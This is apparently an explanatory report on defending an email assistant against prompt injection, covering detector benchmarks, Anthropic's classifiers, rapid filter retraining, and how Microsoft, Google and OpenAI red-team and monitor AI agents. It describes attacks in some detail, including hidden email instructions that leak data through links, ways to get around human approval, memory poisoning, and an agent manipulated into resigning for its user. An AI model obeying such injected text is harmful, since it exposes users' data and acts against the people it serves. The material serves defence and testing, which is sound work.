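The best detector also depends on the test. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several types on familiar and unfamiliar data. Classifiers built on small language models did best overall, but a simple word-based classifier was competitive on one set of difficult cases. They recommend comparing detectors at a fixed, low false-positive rate, because a detector that ranks attacks above harmless texts well can still miss many attacks when the company can tolerate only a few false alarms.

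### Llama models and the OWASP categories

Shahin and Alsmadi wrote ten attack prompts for each of the ten risks in OWASP's list and asked ten of Meta's Llama models whether each prompt was safe. They counted any answer containing the word "unsafe" as a detection. Llama Guard 3-1B, one of the smallest models, detected 76%. A general-purpose model of similar size detected 73%, the larger Llama Guard 3-8B detected 33%, and two general-purpose models not trained to follow instructions detected none.

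Shahin and Alsmadi's test is too limited to support their conclusion that small, specialised models are often better at security than large general ones. All 100 prompts were attacks, so there is no false-positive rate, and a program that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 100%. The two models that scored zero may have failed to answer the question, because the scoring counted any reply without the word "unsafe" as "safe".

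The samples are also small. A result of 76 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 66% and 84%, so the top two models could be equally good. With only ten prompts per category, seven detections are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. One model detected all ten direct prompt injections and none of the ten attempts to extract a system prompt. That gap is probably real, but most of the differences between categories could be due to chance.

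Llama Guard 3-1B caught 42% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's test, compared with 76% here. Its catch rate evidently depends a lot on the attacks and on how testers phrase the question, so the company couldn't use either figure to predict how it would perform on hostile emails. Shahin and Alsmadi suggest combining models that are good at different categories. This could catch more attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms if any one model could trigger an alarm.

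### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published figures on detectors that it tried on live traffic. The detectors look only for jailbreaks that seek information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they wouldn't flag an email asking for invoices. But Anthropic measured catch rate, refusals and cost together, which few of the tests above did.

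*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the first version works. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask about. A language model writes example questions and answers for each item, and software then translates them, rephrases them or adds known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic used the results to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

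The 2025 results come from two systems. The first was a prototype tested in a bug-bounty programme, where about 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so no company could have used it without changes.

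The other system was a later version for chemical weapons only. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of types left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an additional 19 of 5,000 sampled live conversations (0.38%) and required 23.7% more computation. The human attackers hadn't attacked this version, so the practical refusal rate and the results of the long human test come from different systems.

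The bug-bounty programme also exposed a software error outside the classifiers that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A company should test both whether the detector raises an alarm and whether the alarm stops the action.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. Attackers had beaten the old design by making the question or the answer look harmless by itself, so the new classifier reads both together. Anthropic then added a first stage that uses little compute, checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the main classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already produces internally while writing its answer.

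| System | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computing cost at about 1%. A company that spends $10,000 a month running a model would pay about $100 more per month, compared with $2,370 more for the 2025 system.

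The cost savings are large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in about 695,000 on the oldest design. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. The two-stage system without the probe held up in the bug-bounty programme, but outside experts working with automated tools later found universal jailbreaks for it.

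Anthropic also says that the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original, based on refusal rates of 0.05% for the new system and 0.38% for the original in 2025. The oldest design in the table refused 0.073% after Anthropic set its thresholds to meet a stricter limit on refusals. Compared with that rate, the reduction is about a third. The new system also refuses slightly more harmless requests than the two-stage version without the probe.

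Anthropic ran the final two-stage system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests. Out of a million requests, that is about 55,000 rechecks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were real attacks and the system caught all of them, 20% of its refusals would be correct. The second stage is also software, so no person has to read the 55,000 exchanges.

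The company with the email assistant can't build a probe, because it rents its model. It can still screen everything with a classifier that uses little compute and send only what that flags to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues used 5.4 times less compute this way than by running a single classifier on everything, but a factor of about three came from updating that single classifier.

Larger classifiers seem to work better when other things are equal. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks, the opposite of the pattern in the Llama test. A small classifier is a sensible first stage because it costs little to run, and the company can use a larger one for the few texts it flags.

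### Retraining a filter from a few examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some attacks will always succeed and measured how quickly a filter could learn from them. They used six known jailbreak methods against three models, including GPT-4o. For each method, they showed a language model a successful example and had it write 1,000 prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. They then retrained an input filter on these prompts, mixed with harmless ones.

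Given one real example of each attack method, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds and by a factor of more than 15 on unseen, altered versions of the methods. Much of this reduction came from the generated variants. Averaged over both sets of attacks, the success rate was about 12% when the filter was trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% when it was trained with the full set of variants.

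Peng and colleagues also had a language model write search patterns to block the same attacks. These patterns cut the success rate of familiar kinds of attack by a factor of more than 15 but were much less effective against altered versions. A pattern is therefore useful as a same-day fix while the team retrains the classifier.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. The increase may be larger in practice, because the harmless prompts for training and for the refusal test came from the same public collection of chats. The experiment also begins after someone has noticed a successful attack, and noticing it may be the slowest step in practice. A quick repair can't undo that first attack. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits attacks that do limited damage each time, so it would protect poorly against an email that can steal a whole mailbox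 at the first attempt.

Later work supports parts of the idea. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers before release on generated variations of known attacks, and adding more types of variation generally improved the results. They name rapid response as a useful addition to classifiers, and Google describes its own retraining cycle for Workspace. But Shire and Kim found that generated harmless examples corrected a detector's mistakes on similar texts and left many mistakes on texts from elsewhere. A team that retrains a filter should therefore test it on attacks and mail that were not used to produce the variants.

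### Detectors for the email assistant

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that determined attackers defeated most published defences when they could adapt to them. People who build defences reply that no single layer has to be perfect. Sharma and colleagues make this case for their classifiers, which they expect to work alongside monitoring for new jailbreaks, fast repairs and the model's own training.

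Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. In Anthropic's tests, the mistakes of the probe and the main classifier overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone. Two detectors trained on the same public datasets may miss the same emails, so the company would gain more by pairing a text classifier with a tool-call check. Limited permissions, such as a "send" tool that refuses unconfirmed addresses, add a layer that doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

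The company can also match its response to the detector's score. At a low score, the software could record the score without interrupting anyone. At a medium score, the assistant could ask the employee to confirm the full address. At a high score, the software could leave the email out of the block and tell the employee why. A false alarm then usually requires a click instead of causing a lost message. The threshold for asking can't be too low, though, because employees who see many needless warnings will start approving them without reading.

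The company should run a detector silently on live mail for a few weeks, as Anthropic did with its final system, before letting it block anything. Nearly all mail is harmless, so the share the detector flags is close to its false-positive rate, and nobody has to label thousands of messages to measure it. Staff should still read a sample of the alarms in case some are real attacks. At 40,000 requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 400 false alarms a day, and 0.05% means 20.

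A small test set can't distinguish those two rates. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean attack tests, the company would need about 6,000 harmless messages with no flags to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.05%.

Running a detector silently can't show its catch rate, because nobody knows how many attacks it missed. To measure the catch rate, the red team has to plant attacks in test mailboxes, including some of a type that wasn't in the detector's training data.

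## How Microsoft, Google and OpenAI say they find and fix attacks

Release tests and detectors both need a steady supply of new attacks. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have each published accounts of how they find and respond to attacks on their own products. A company that rents its model can copy most of what Microsoft and Google do, but not the central step in OpenAI's process, which is retraining the model. The companies' accounts leave out most of the figures that would show how well the programmes work.

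### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to test older kinds of machine learning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. Some were models by themselves, and others were applications built on models, such as office assistants.

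The team describes every attack in terms of the system, the actor the team is imitating, the techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the impact. The table does this for two of the paper's examples, a hypothetical assistant that summarises email and a real flaw in a video-processing application.

| Part of the scheme | Email assistant (hypothetical) | Video application (real) |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | A generative AI service that accepts uploaded videos |
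| Actor | A scammer | A hostile user |
| Technique | An email with a hidden instruction to show a malicious link | A specially written video file |
| Weakness | The model often can't tell instructions from data | An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, which let a file make the server send requests to internal systems |
| Impact | The user clicks the link and loses data or installs malware | The attacker may reach internal systems and gain extra privileges |
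| Fix | Not specified | The service updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network |

Distinguishing the technique from the weakness helps with repairs. If the company's email assistant will send mail to any address, an attacker can exploit that by putting instructions in white text, a PDF attachment or a calendar invite. Filtering out white text would stop one technique but leave the weakness in place.

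The actor can also be an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident, and Microsoft's team imitates these users too. For example, an employee might ask the email assistant to reply to everyone on a thread without noticing that a supplier is on it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend planning an operation by starting with impact, the last item in the scheme, and working backwards. A team that started from a list of well-known jailbreaks could spend a week on a minor problem, such as getting the model to swear. For the email assistant, the team might start with private invoices reaching a stranger. It would then list the ways an invoice could leave the company, such as a sent message or a link that contains the text, and ask who could get the model to use each one.

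A model's abilities also affect which tests are worth running. Small models often can't read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste to test them with encoded attacks. A company that later switches to a larger model should add those tests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. The sophisticated attacks use a model's internal parameters to calculate which text will change its answer. They need a lot of computing power and usually require access that commercial systems don't give.

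In one operation, the team used prompts in languages with little training text to learn about an application's internal functions. It then injected an instruction that made the application write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. The team wrote the injections by hand. Testing the model alone wouldn't have found this attack, which also depended on the application's code.

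The FFmpeg flaw wasn't specific to language models, and a red team that only wrote prompts would have missed it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who used the length of each piece of text in transit to work out the content of encrypted answers from Microsoft Copilot and GPT-4. Only sending the data more securely could fix that weakness.

Microsoft's red team looks for weaknesses, and the product teams develop the fixes. This keeps the people who wrote the software from deciding how hard to attack it, and leaves the repair to those who know the code. A finding can also go unfixed if neither team follows it up, so somebody has to check the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair because a fix can introduce new risks. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 models. They don't say how many of the red team's findings the product teams fixed.

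### Microsoft's newer findings on agents

The red team has grown since that paper. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), up from the 67 that the news site DIGIT reported for 2024. Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. One operation can cover several products, but the team probably still can't attack everything Microsoft releases.

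Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes what the team learned from a year of attacking agents. Its testers most consistently succeeded by getting around human approval, which is the main safeguard on the email assistant. They used several methods:

- They sent so many requests for approval that people stopped reading them.
- In systems where the model decides when to ask for approval, they manipulated it into not asking.
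- They split a harmful action into small steps, none of which seemed to need a review.

In several operations, the testers used a message from outside to cause a serious result, such as data theft, without anyone doing more than starting the agent.

Microsoft recommends that code decide when to ask for approval, and that the approval message describe the actual tool call, because an attacker can influence the agent's description of what it is about to do. The email assistant's "send" screen should therefore take the full address and the list of attachments from the "send" command. If the screen showed a summary written by the model, such as "reply to supplier", the employee might approve a message to someone else. Microsoft also recommends stronger approval for actions that nobody can undo.

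Other successful attacks involved an agent's long-term memory. One successful injection was enough to plant an instruction there that could affect later sessions. Many of the most harmful attacks began with the testers learning which tools the agent had, often by simply asking it. A prompt that reveals tool names deserves an entry in the catalogue because it makes other attacks easier, even if it looks harmless by itself.

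Microsoft gives these frequencies only in words, such as "very high frequency", so readers can't tell whether testers bypassed human approval in half the operations or nearly all of them. The finding is still fairly credible, because Microsoft sells agents and has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of human approval.

Microsoft's red team built RAMPART, an open-source testing tool, to keep old attacks from returning. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that developers can use it to turn the red team's findings and past incidents into repeatable tests. RAMPART runs these tests automatically on every code change, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, and Microsoft used it internally before releasing it. The company with the email assistant could add such tests to its weekly set.

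### Google's attack catalogue

Gavish describes a process built around a single catalogue of attacks on Google Workspace, the company's office software, which includes Gmail and Docs. New attacks come from four sources:

- Human red teams imitate realistic users and attack the products.
- Software generates attacks, tries them and revises them.
- Outside researchers report attacks in return for rewards.
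- Staff collect attacks that other people have published in blogs, news reports and social media posts.

Google's staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is already in the catalogue, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to an owner. When someone publishes an attack on another company's product, reproducing it shows whether Google's products have the same weakness.

Google then updates its defences, starting with the quickest changes. A central Policy Engine holds fixed rules about which tools the assistant may use in sequence, which web addresses to remove and when to ask the user for confirmation. Staff can change these rules by editing a configuration, without retraining a model. They can also add a search pattern to block a specific attack. Google takes longer to retrain classifiers and rewrite the instructions for defences based on language models. It also uses the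 new attacks to train Gemini itself. Microsoft (2025) likewise uses fixed rules to block known ways of stealing data.

### One email through Google's process

Suppose an outside researcher discovers an email that steals data through Gemini in Gmail. It looks like a meeting invitation but contains a hidden instruction for Gemini to end its summary with a "View agenda" link, and to put the text of the user's latest bank message in the link's web address. If the user clicks the link, the text goes to the attacker. The attacker uses a link because, according to Google, Gemini doesn't load outside images, so a hidden image wouldn't work. The numbers below are invented.

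1. Report. The researcher sends the email and a recording of the result to Google's reward programme.

2. Reproduction. Google's staff send the email to a test account and ask for a summary 40 times. The link appears in 12 of the summaries.

3. Duplicates. The catalogue already contains hidden text in emails, but nothing that puts another message's text into a link. The staff create a new entry and connect it to the older ones.

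4. Classification and owner. They record the technique as a hidden instruction in an email and the impact as data theft through a link. The team responsible for links in Gemini's answers becomes the owner.

5. First fix. The owner blocks the researcher's web address, which stops only this copy. A broader rule then removes any link that combines an outside address with text from another message.

6. Variants. Software called Simula writes 2,000 versions of the attack, some in other languages and some about invoices or parcels. Staff use 1,500 for training and hold back 500.

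7. Slower fixes. Engineers retrain the classifier that looks for hostile emails and revise the instructions for the defences that use language models. The variants also go into the training data for a later version of Gemini.

8. Measurement. Staff run the 500 held-back variants against Gmail with the new classifier on and again with it off. The attack succeeds 90 times without it and ten times with it, so the success rate falls from 18% to 2%.

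The result in step 8 depends on which other defences are on. If the link rule from step 5 stays active, it might block every attack in both runs, and the new classifier would appear to have no effect. Testers should therefore measure each defence with the others off, then run them all together to see what an attacker would face.

Gavish says that Google separates the email variants into training and validation sets but doesn't explain how. If staff split them at random, the classifier will have trained on close copies of the test emails. Holding back every email on one topic, such as invoices, would be a harder test.

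The tests should also include harmless invitations, to count false alarms. Gavish says that training Gemini on new attacks didn't make it worse at ordinary tasks, but doesn't publish the measurements.

### Paying outsiders for attacks

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders who report security flaws. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* counts over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, for which it had paid more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounty programmes. The payments averaged roughly $360 per report, or a little over $2,100 for each report that led to a change.

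Google has paid much more per report at live events, where it invites researchers to attack its products together. According to Google (2025), an event on language model products produced 35 reports and over $87,000 in rewards, or about $2,500 per report. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards for an AI event in Tokyo, or about $5,700 per report. These researchers may find more serious flaws because Google picks them and can let them try features before release. Google doesn't compare the severity of reports from the two routes.

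heise online's *Google* puts Google's total rewards for AI flaws in 2025 at $890,000. This is about 5% of the roughly $17 million that Google paid for all kinds of security flaws that year.

Rewards may be a small part of a bounty programme's cost, because staff also have to read and reproduce the reports, even if five in six lead to no change. At three hours per report, 140 reports would take 420 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. The company also needs written rules on what counts as a flaw, or staff will spend much of that time arguing over whether odd chatbot replies qualify.

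Outsiders have trouble testing an internal application such as the email assistant, because they can't see what it did with their message. The company could give a few trusted researchers a test account with made-up emails. This would also keep them away from real employees' mail.

### OpenAI's trained attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds and fixes attacks on Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training makes successful behaviour more likely.

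The attacker model writes a hostile text and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text, and returns the agent's written reasoning and every action it took. The attacker model uses this record to revise the text, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version. People outside OpenAI can't see the agent's full reasoning, so the in-house attacker gets more information from each failed attempt than a criminal would.

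One attack it found used an email instructing the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI says the attacker can also direct the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had appeared in neither human red teaming nor outside reports.

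When the attacker model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, concentrating on the attacks that still work. Engineers also study the records for ways to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and the surrounding software. OpenAI had recently given all Atlas users an agent retrained in this way, but didn't publish how often the attacks succeeded before and after the update. OpenAI can also imitate attacks seen in live use and put them through the same process.

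OpenAI uses other defenses in addition to training. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like an ordinary follow-up about company restructuring and claims that the assistant has permission to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss attacks this well developed because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie.

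OpenAI therefore also checks the data ChatGPT sends out. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside address, a defence called Safe Url either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. The company with the email assistant could add a similar check to its own software.

### OpenAI's later figures

OpenAI has published more measurements for GPT-Red, a stronger attacker model that it announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training the attacker against a varied group of models that were learning to resist it at the same time. Early versions trained against only one target kept reusing a narrow set of attacks. Training against a varied group forced the attacker to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

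OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the GPT-Red system succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios based on the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, compared with 13% for people. Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison using average attack success rates, so it is unclear whether the 13% is the share of scenarios in which any person succeeded or an average over individual attacks, which would be lower. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try.

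Part of the advantage comes from being able to test attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model without this special training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it first, but it did much better when it could test and revise.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and held back several kinds of attack to check the result. It trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area of use, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-back group and 89% in the best one. Many attacks still got through, though they were hard ones that had worked on earlier models, and scoring errors made a perfect result impossible in some tests.

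OpenAI's announcement gives more prominence to a 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but an attack success rate below 4% is more relevant to the email assistant, which faces mostly indirect ones. GPT-Red achieved that rate against GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's copy of the competition, without the additional defences of a live product. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the original competition, but those attacks were not adaptive.

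OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. To get the price cut, it pretended to be a trusted administrator. Checking the sender's identity in ordinary code would probably have stopped this. When OpenAI published the result, new safeguards were still in testing.

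### The programmes compared

The table compares the three programmes. None of the companies says how long a typical repair takes, so the second row covers only what they say about the first response.

| | Microsoft | Google Workspace | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new attacks | Red-team operations, by hand and with software | Human and automated red teams, bounty reports, public disclosures | Trained attacker models, human red teams, outside reports, attacks in live use |
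| Speed of first fix | No times; product teams choose the fix | Rules change faster than models; no times | "Rapid response", with no times |
| Means of validation | Repeated rounds of attack and repair; automatic tests after code changes | Held-out attacks on several products, with and without each defence | Held-out attacks, datasets and one whole area of use; new attacks on the updated model |
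| Resources needed | Skilled testers, and product teams with time for repairs | Staff to sort reports, software to write variants, classifiers to retrain | Control of the model's parameters and a great deal of computing power |

The differences partly reflect what each company was describing. Microsoft's paper covers many unrelated products, so it offers a way of thinking that applies to all of them. Another Microsoft case study covers a single browsing feature for Copilot, which the company prepared by red-teaming realistic attacks, adding layers of defence and releasing a preview first. Google describes one family of products, where staff can test every new defence on the same set of emails and documents. OpenAI's accounts concentrate on the model, which it can retrain. The table compares only published descriptions, and all three companies probably do much that they haven't written about.

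### What a small company can copy

Microsoft's scheme is free to use. The company with the email assistant can describe every attack using the same parts and start planning from the harm it most wants to prevent. It can also assign finding and fixing flaws to different people. In a firm with only three developers, one could spend a week each quarter attacking a colleague's work.

Google's catalogue can be an ordinary issue tracker with fields for technique, weakness, impact, owner and status. The company can add a rule in its own software on the day it confirms an attack. It can then have a language model write 100 variants of the attack, hold back every variant of one kind, and test a copy of the assistant with the defence on and off. None of this requires access to the model's parameters. RAMPART can run the resulting tests. Microsoft (2025) also offers a ready-made attack tool in its Foundry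 service, the AI Red Teaming Agent.

A small company can copy part of OpenAI's method. The GPT-5.5 result suggests that a general-purpose model becomes a much better attacker when it can try its attacks and read the results. The company could have one model write a hostile email, plant the email in a test mailbox, show the model a trace of the assistant's actions and ask it for a better version. Fifty goals with 30 revisions each would take 1,500 calls to the attacking model and 6,000 calls to the assistant's model, if the assistant makes four calls per request. A rented model may refuse to write attacks, and the provider's terms may forbid it, so the company should check both before relying on this method.

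A company can retrain its main model only if that model is open-weight. It could train the model on its own catalogue, but would then have to check that the assistant still does its normal work. It couldn't match OpenAI's scale, since GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models.

Companies that rent a model get some of the benefit without doing the training. If their supplier releases a more resistant version, they can switch to it after running their own tests. They are still responsible for setting limits on the assistant's tools.

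If time is short, the company should begin with the catalogue and the code rules. Buying software that generates thousands of attacks would do little good if nobody were responsible for fixing the flaws they exposed.

### What the accounts leave out

The accounts contain few independent checks. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft is certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot. An auditor can confirm that a company follows a management process without measuring how often a hostile email succeeds. Outsiders sometimes test the products. Fortune (2025) notes that Brave, a browser company, disclosed a flaw in a rival AI browser and warned that all such browsers are vulnerable to attacks like indirect prompt injection. Brave may have an interest in giving this warning because it competes with OpenAI's browser, Atlas, but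 OpenAI also says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Many of the numbers have no denominator or starting point. Google says its process generated 75% more synthetic data, but doesn't say what level it started from, and more data doesn't necessarily make a defence better. Microsoft says it processed over 11,000 submissions to its security response centre in 2025, but doesn't say what share concerned AI. Google's bounty figure of one change for every six reports is the most useful of these numbers, though it covers only one of the four sources for the catalogue.

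None of the companies publishes the time between the discovery of an attack and the first fix. They have good reason to keep the details of an attack secret until it is fixed, but publishing a median fix time afterwards would do little to help attackers. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a "rapid" response takes hours or weeks.

The companies also say little about repairs that didn't work. Microsoft says its year of testing agents proved some of its earlier predictions wrong, but doesn't say which. In a post about manipulated AI recommendations, Microsoft says in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. This is weak evidence of a repair unless readers know how many times Microsoft tried to reproduce the behaviour.

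A small company can collect the missing figures for its own assistant by adding four dates to each catalogue entry: when someone reported the attack, when staff reproduced it, when the first fix went live and when a test confirmed the fix. It should also record who found the attack. If the company confirms 40 attacks in a year and its own team found 28 of them first, the team's share is 70%. The true share is probably lower, because criminals don't report the attacks they find.

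## Finding new threats in live use and outside reports

An attack catalogue contains only known attacks. To find new ones, a company can search its own traffic for activity it can't explain and follow what others report about theirs. Both methods uncovered real attacks in 2026, though neither can show how many went unnoticed.

### Searching the company's own traffic

A baseline is a record of normal use that a security team can compare with current use. For example, a company could count the messages its assistant sends each day to addresses the assistant has never used before. If the average is 60 and the count varies only by chance, it will rarely exceed 83. The team would notice an attack that added 40 such messages in a day, but not one that added five.

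A separate baseline for each employee would catch those five if they all came from one mailbox, but would also raise more false alarms. With 2,000 employees and ten measures each, a threshold that normal use crosses once in 1,000 days produces 20 alarms a day. Baselines also miss an attack that was already under way when the company recorded them.

Every request that the model's developer bills to the company should have a matching trace. If some don't, a thief may be using the company's API key, the secret code that lets its software call the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used one victim's stolen key for about three weeks. Another attacker rotated stolen keys so that the extra requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Counting unmatched requests would reveal this even if a chart of total use didn't.

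Links between accounts can connect events that look harmless individually. Anthropic noticed that a set of supposedly independent news sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other, and shared hosting tied about 70 such sites to one Claude account. The company with the email assistant can look for links between senders, such as the same hidden text or web address in their emails. This method will miss attackers who keep their operations separate, and may wrongly link unrelated businesses that use the same mailing service.

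Decoy data is false information that no legitimate task needs. For example, the company could add a made-up file of directors' bank details to the document index, with account numbers that no bank would accept. If the assistant tries to send those numbers out, something is wrong, even if nobody knows how the attack worked. The alarm shouldn't go off every time a search returns the file, because an innocent question about directors could bring it up. Decoys won't catch an attacker who asks for a particular real invoice, or an attack that changes an answer without stealing anything.

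The company could also publish an email address that belongs to no employee and have a copy of the assistant process the mail. This copy would have access only to invented data and a "send" tool that records messages without sending them. Little legitimate mail would arrive, so attacks should make up a larger share of what staff read. The decoy mailbox would miss attackers who write only to particular employees.

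Employees can notice problems that no rule describes, such as a reply that mentions a supplier they have never heard of. A "report" button that attaches the request number would let the security team find the trace immediately. But employees can't report a leak that doesn't show on their screens, and those who jailbreak the assistant on purpose won't report it.

Staff should also read some traces that raised no alert. At 40,000 requests a day, reading 200 random traces takes one person most of a working day and covers 0.5% of use. If attackers hijack 100 requests in a month, the chance that that month's samples include at least one is only about 39%. If staff find no attacks in 20 working days, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.075%, which could still mean up to 600 attacks among 800,000 requests.

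The team is much more likely to see an attack if it concentrates on requests in which the assistant read outside text and then sent something out. If there are 800 of these a day and ten are attacks, reviewing 200 gives about a 94% chance of seeing at least one. The team should still read some other traces, because a new attack may not fit this pattern.

Some abuse isn't visible in any single exchange. Anthropic found a company whose dating apps claimed that every profile was human, while more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app. Reviewers therefore sometimes need to read a series of requests from the same user or involving the same sender.

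### Grouping similar requests with Clio

Clustering software groups similar records without predefined categories. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without having staff read millions of conversations. The paper likens the results to Google Trends, which shows patterns in what people search for.

1. Summarise. A model describes each conversation briefly, for example by stating what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details.

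2. Cluster. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a summary of each group.

3. Remove private details. The system drops groups with few conversations or few users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Another model then rates each summary from 1, if it contains direct identifiers such as names, to 5, if it contains only general details.

4. Inspect. Staff look through the remaining groups.

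A company looking for attacks would have to change this design. In an indirect injection, the employee's request looks ordinary, so describing the request won't reveal the attack. The model should also describe what the outside text asked for and what the assistant did that the employee hadn't requested. Suppose 60 emails from different senders tell the assistant to complete a "verification step" by forwarding a file. The emails may be worded very differently, but their descriptions would be similar enough to form a group.

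Attackers vary their wording on a large scale. Anthropic reports that one AI developer sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make it reveal its reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. A phrase filter would struggle with so many versions, even though they all had the same goal.

The minimum group size is a bigger problem, because it hides the first few cases of a new attack. If an attacker sends 30 hostile emails, a minimum of 50 removes them all. The company could let a few security staff see smaller groups, under the same access rules that cover the text of emails. Even the normal summaries need protection, because *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private information from them.

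Attackers may also interfere with the model that writes the descriptions. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), which summarises Google's research, describes malware with extreme prompts in its code comments, meant to trigger a language model's safety features so that an AI security scanner would stop analysing the code. A hostile email could include similar prompts to stop the model from describing it. The company should put all texts that the model refuses to describe in a separate group for someone to read.

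The company could test whether clustering works on its own traffic by adding 60 made-up traces of a new attack to a day's real ones and seeing whether a reviewer notices the group. It could repeat the test with 30 traces and 10. The smallest number that a reviewer reliably notices indicates how large a campaign must be before clustering helps.

### What developers have found by watching use

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on how attackers misuse AI. Anthropic's investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and propaganda.

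Anthropic's first lead on a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic was a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, was using Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station every day. Most of it looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, so a detector that judged one text at a time would have had little evidence of the operation.

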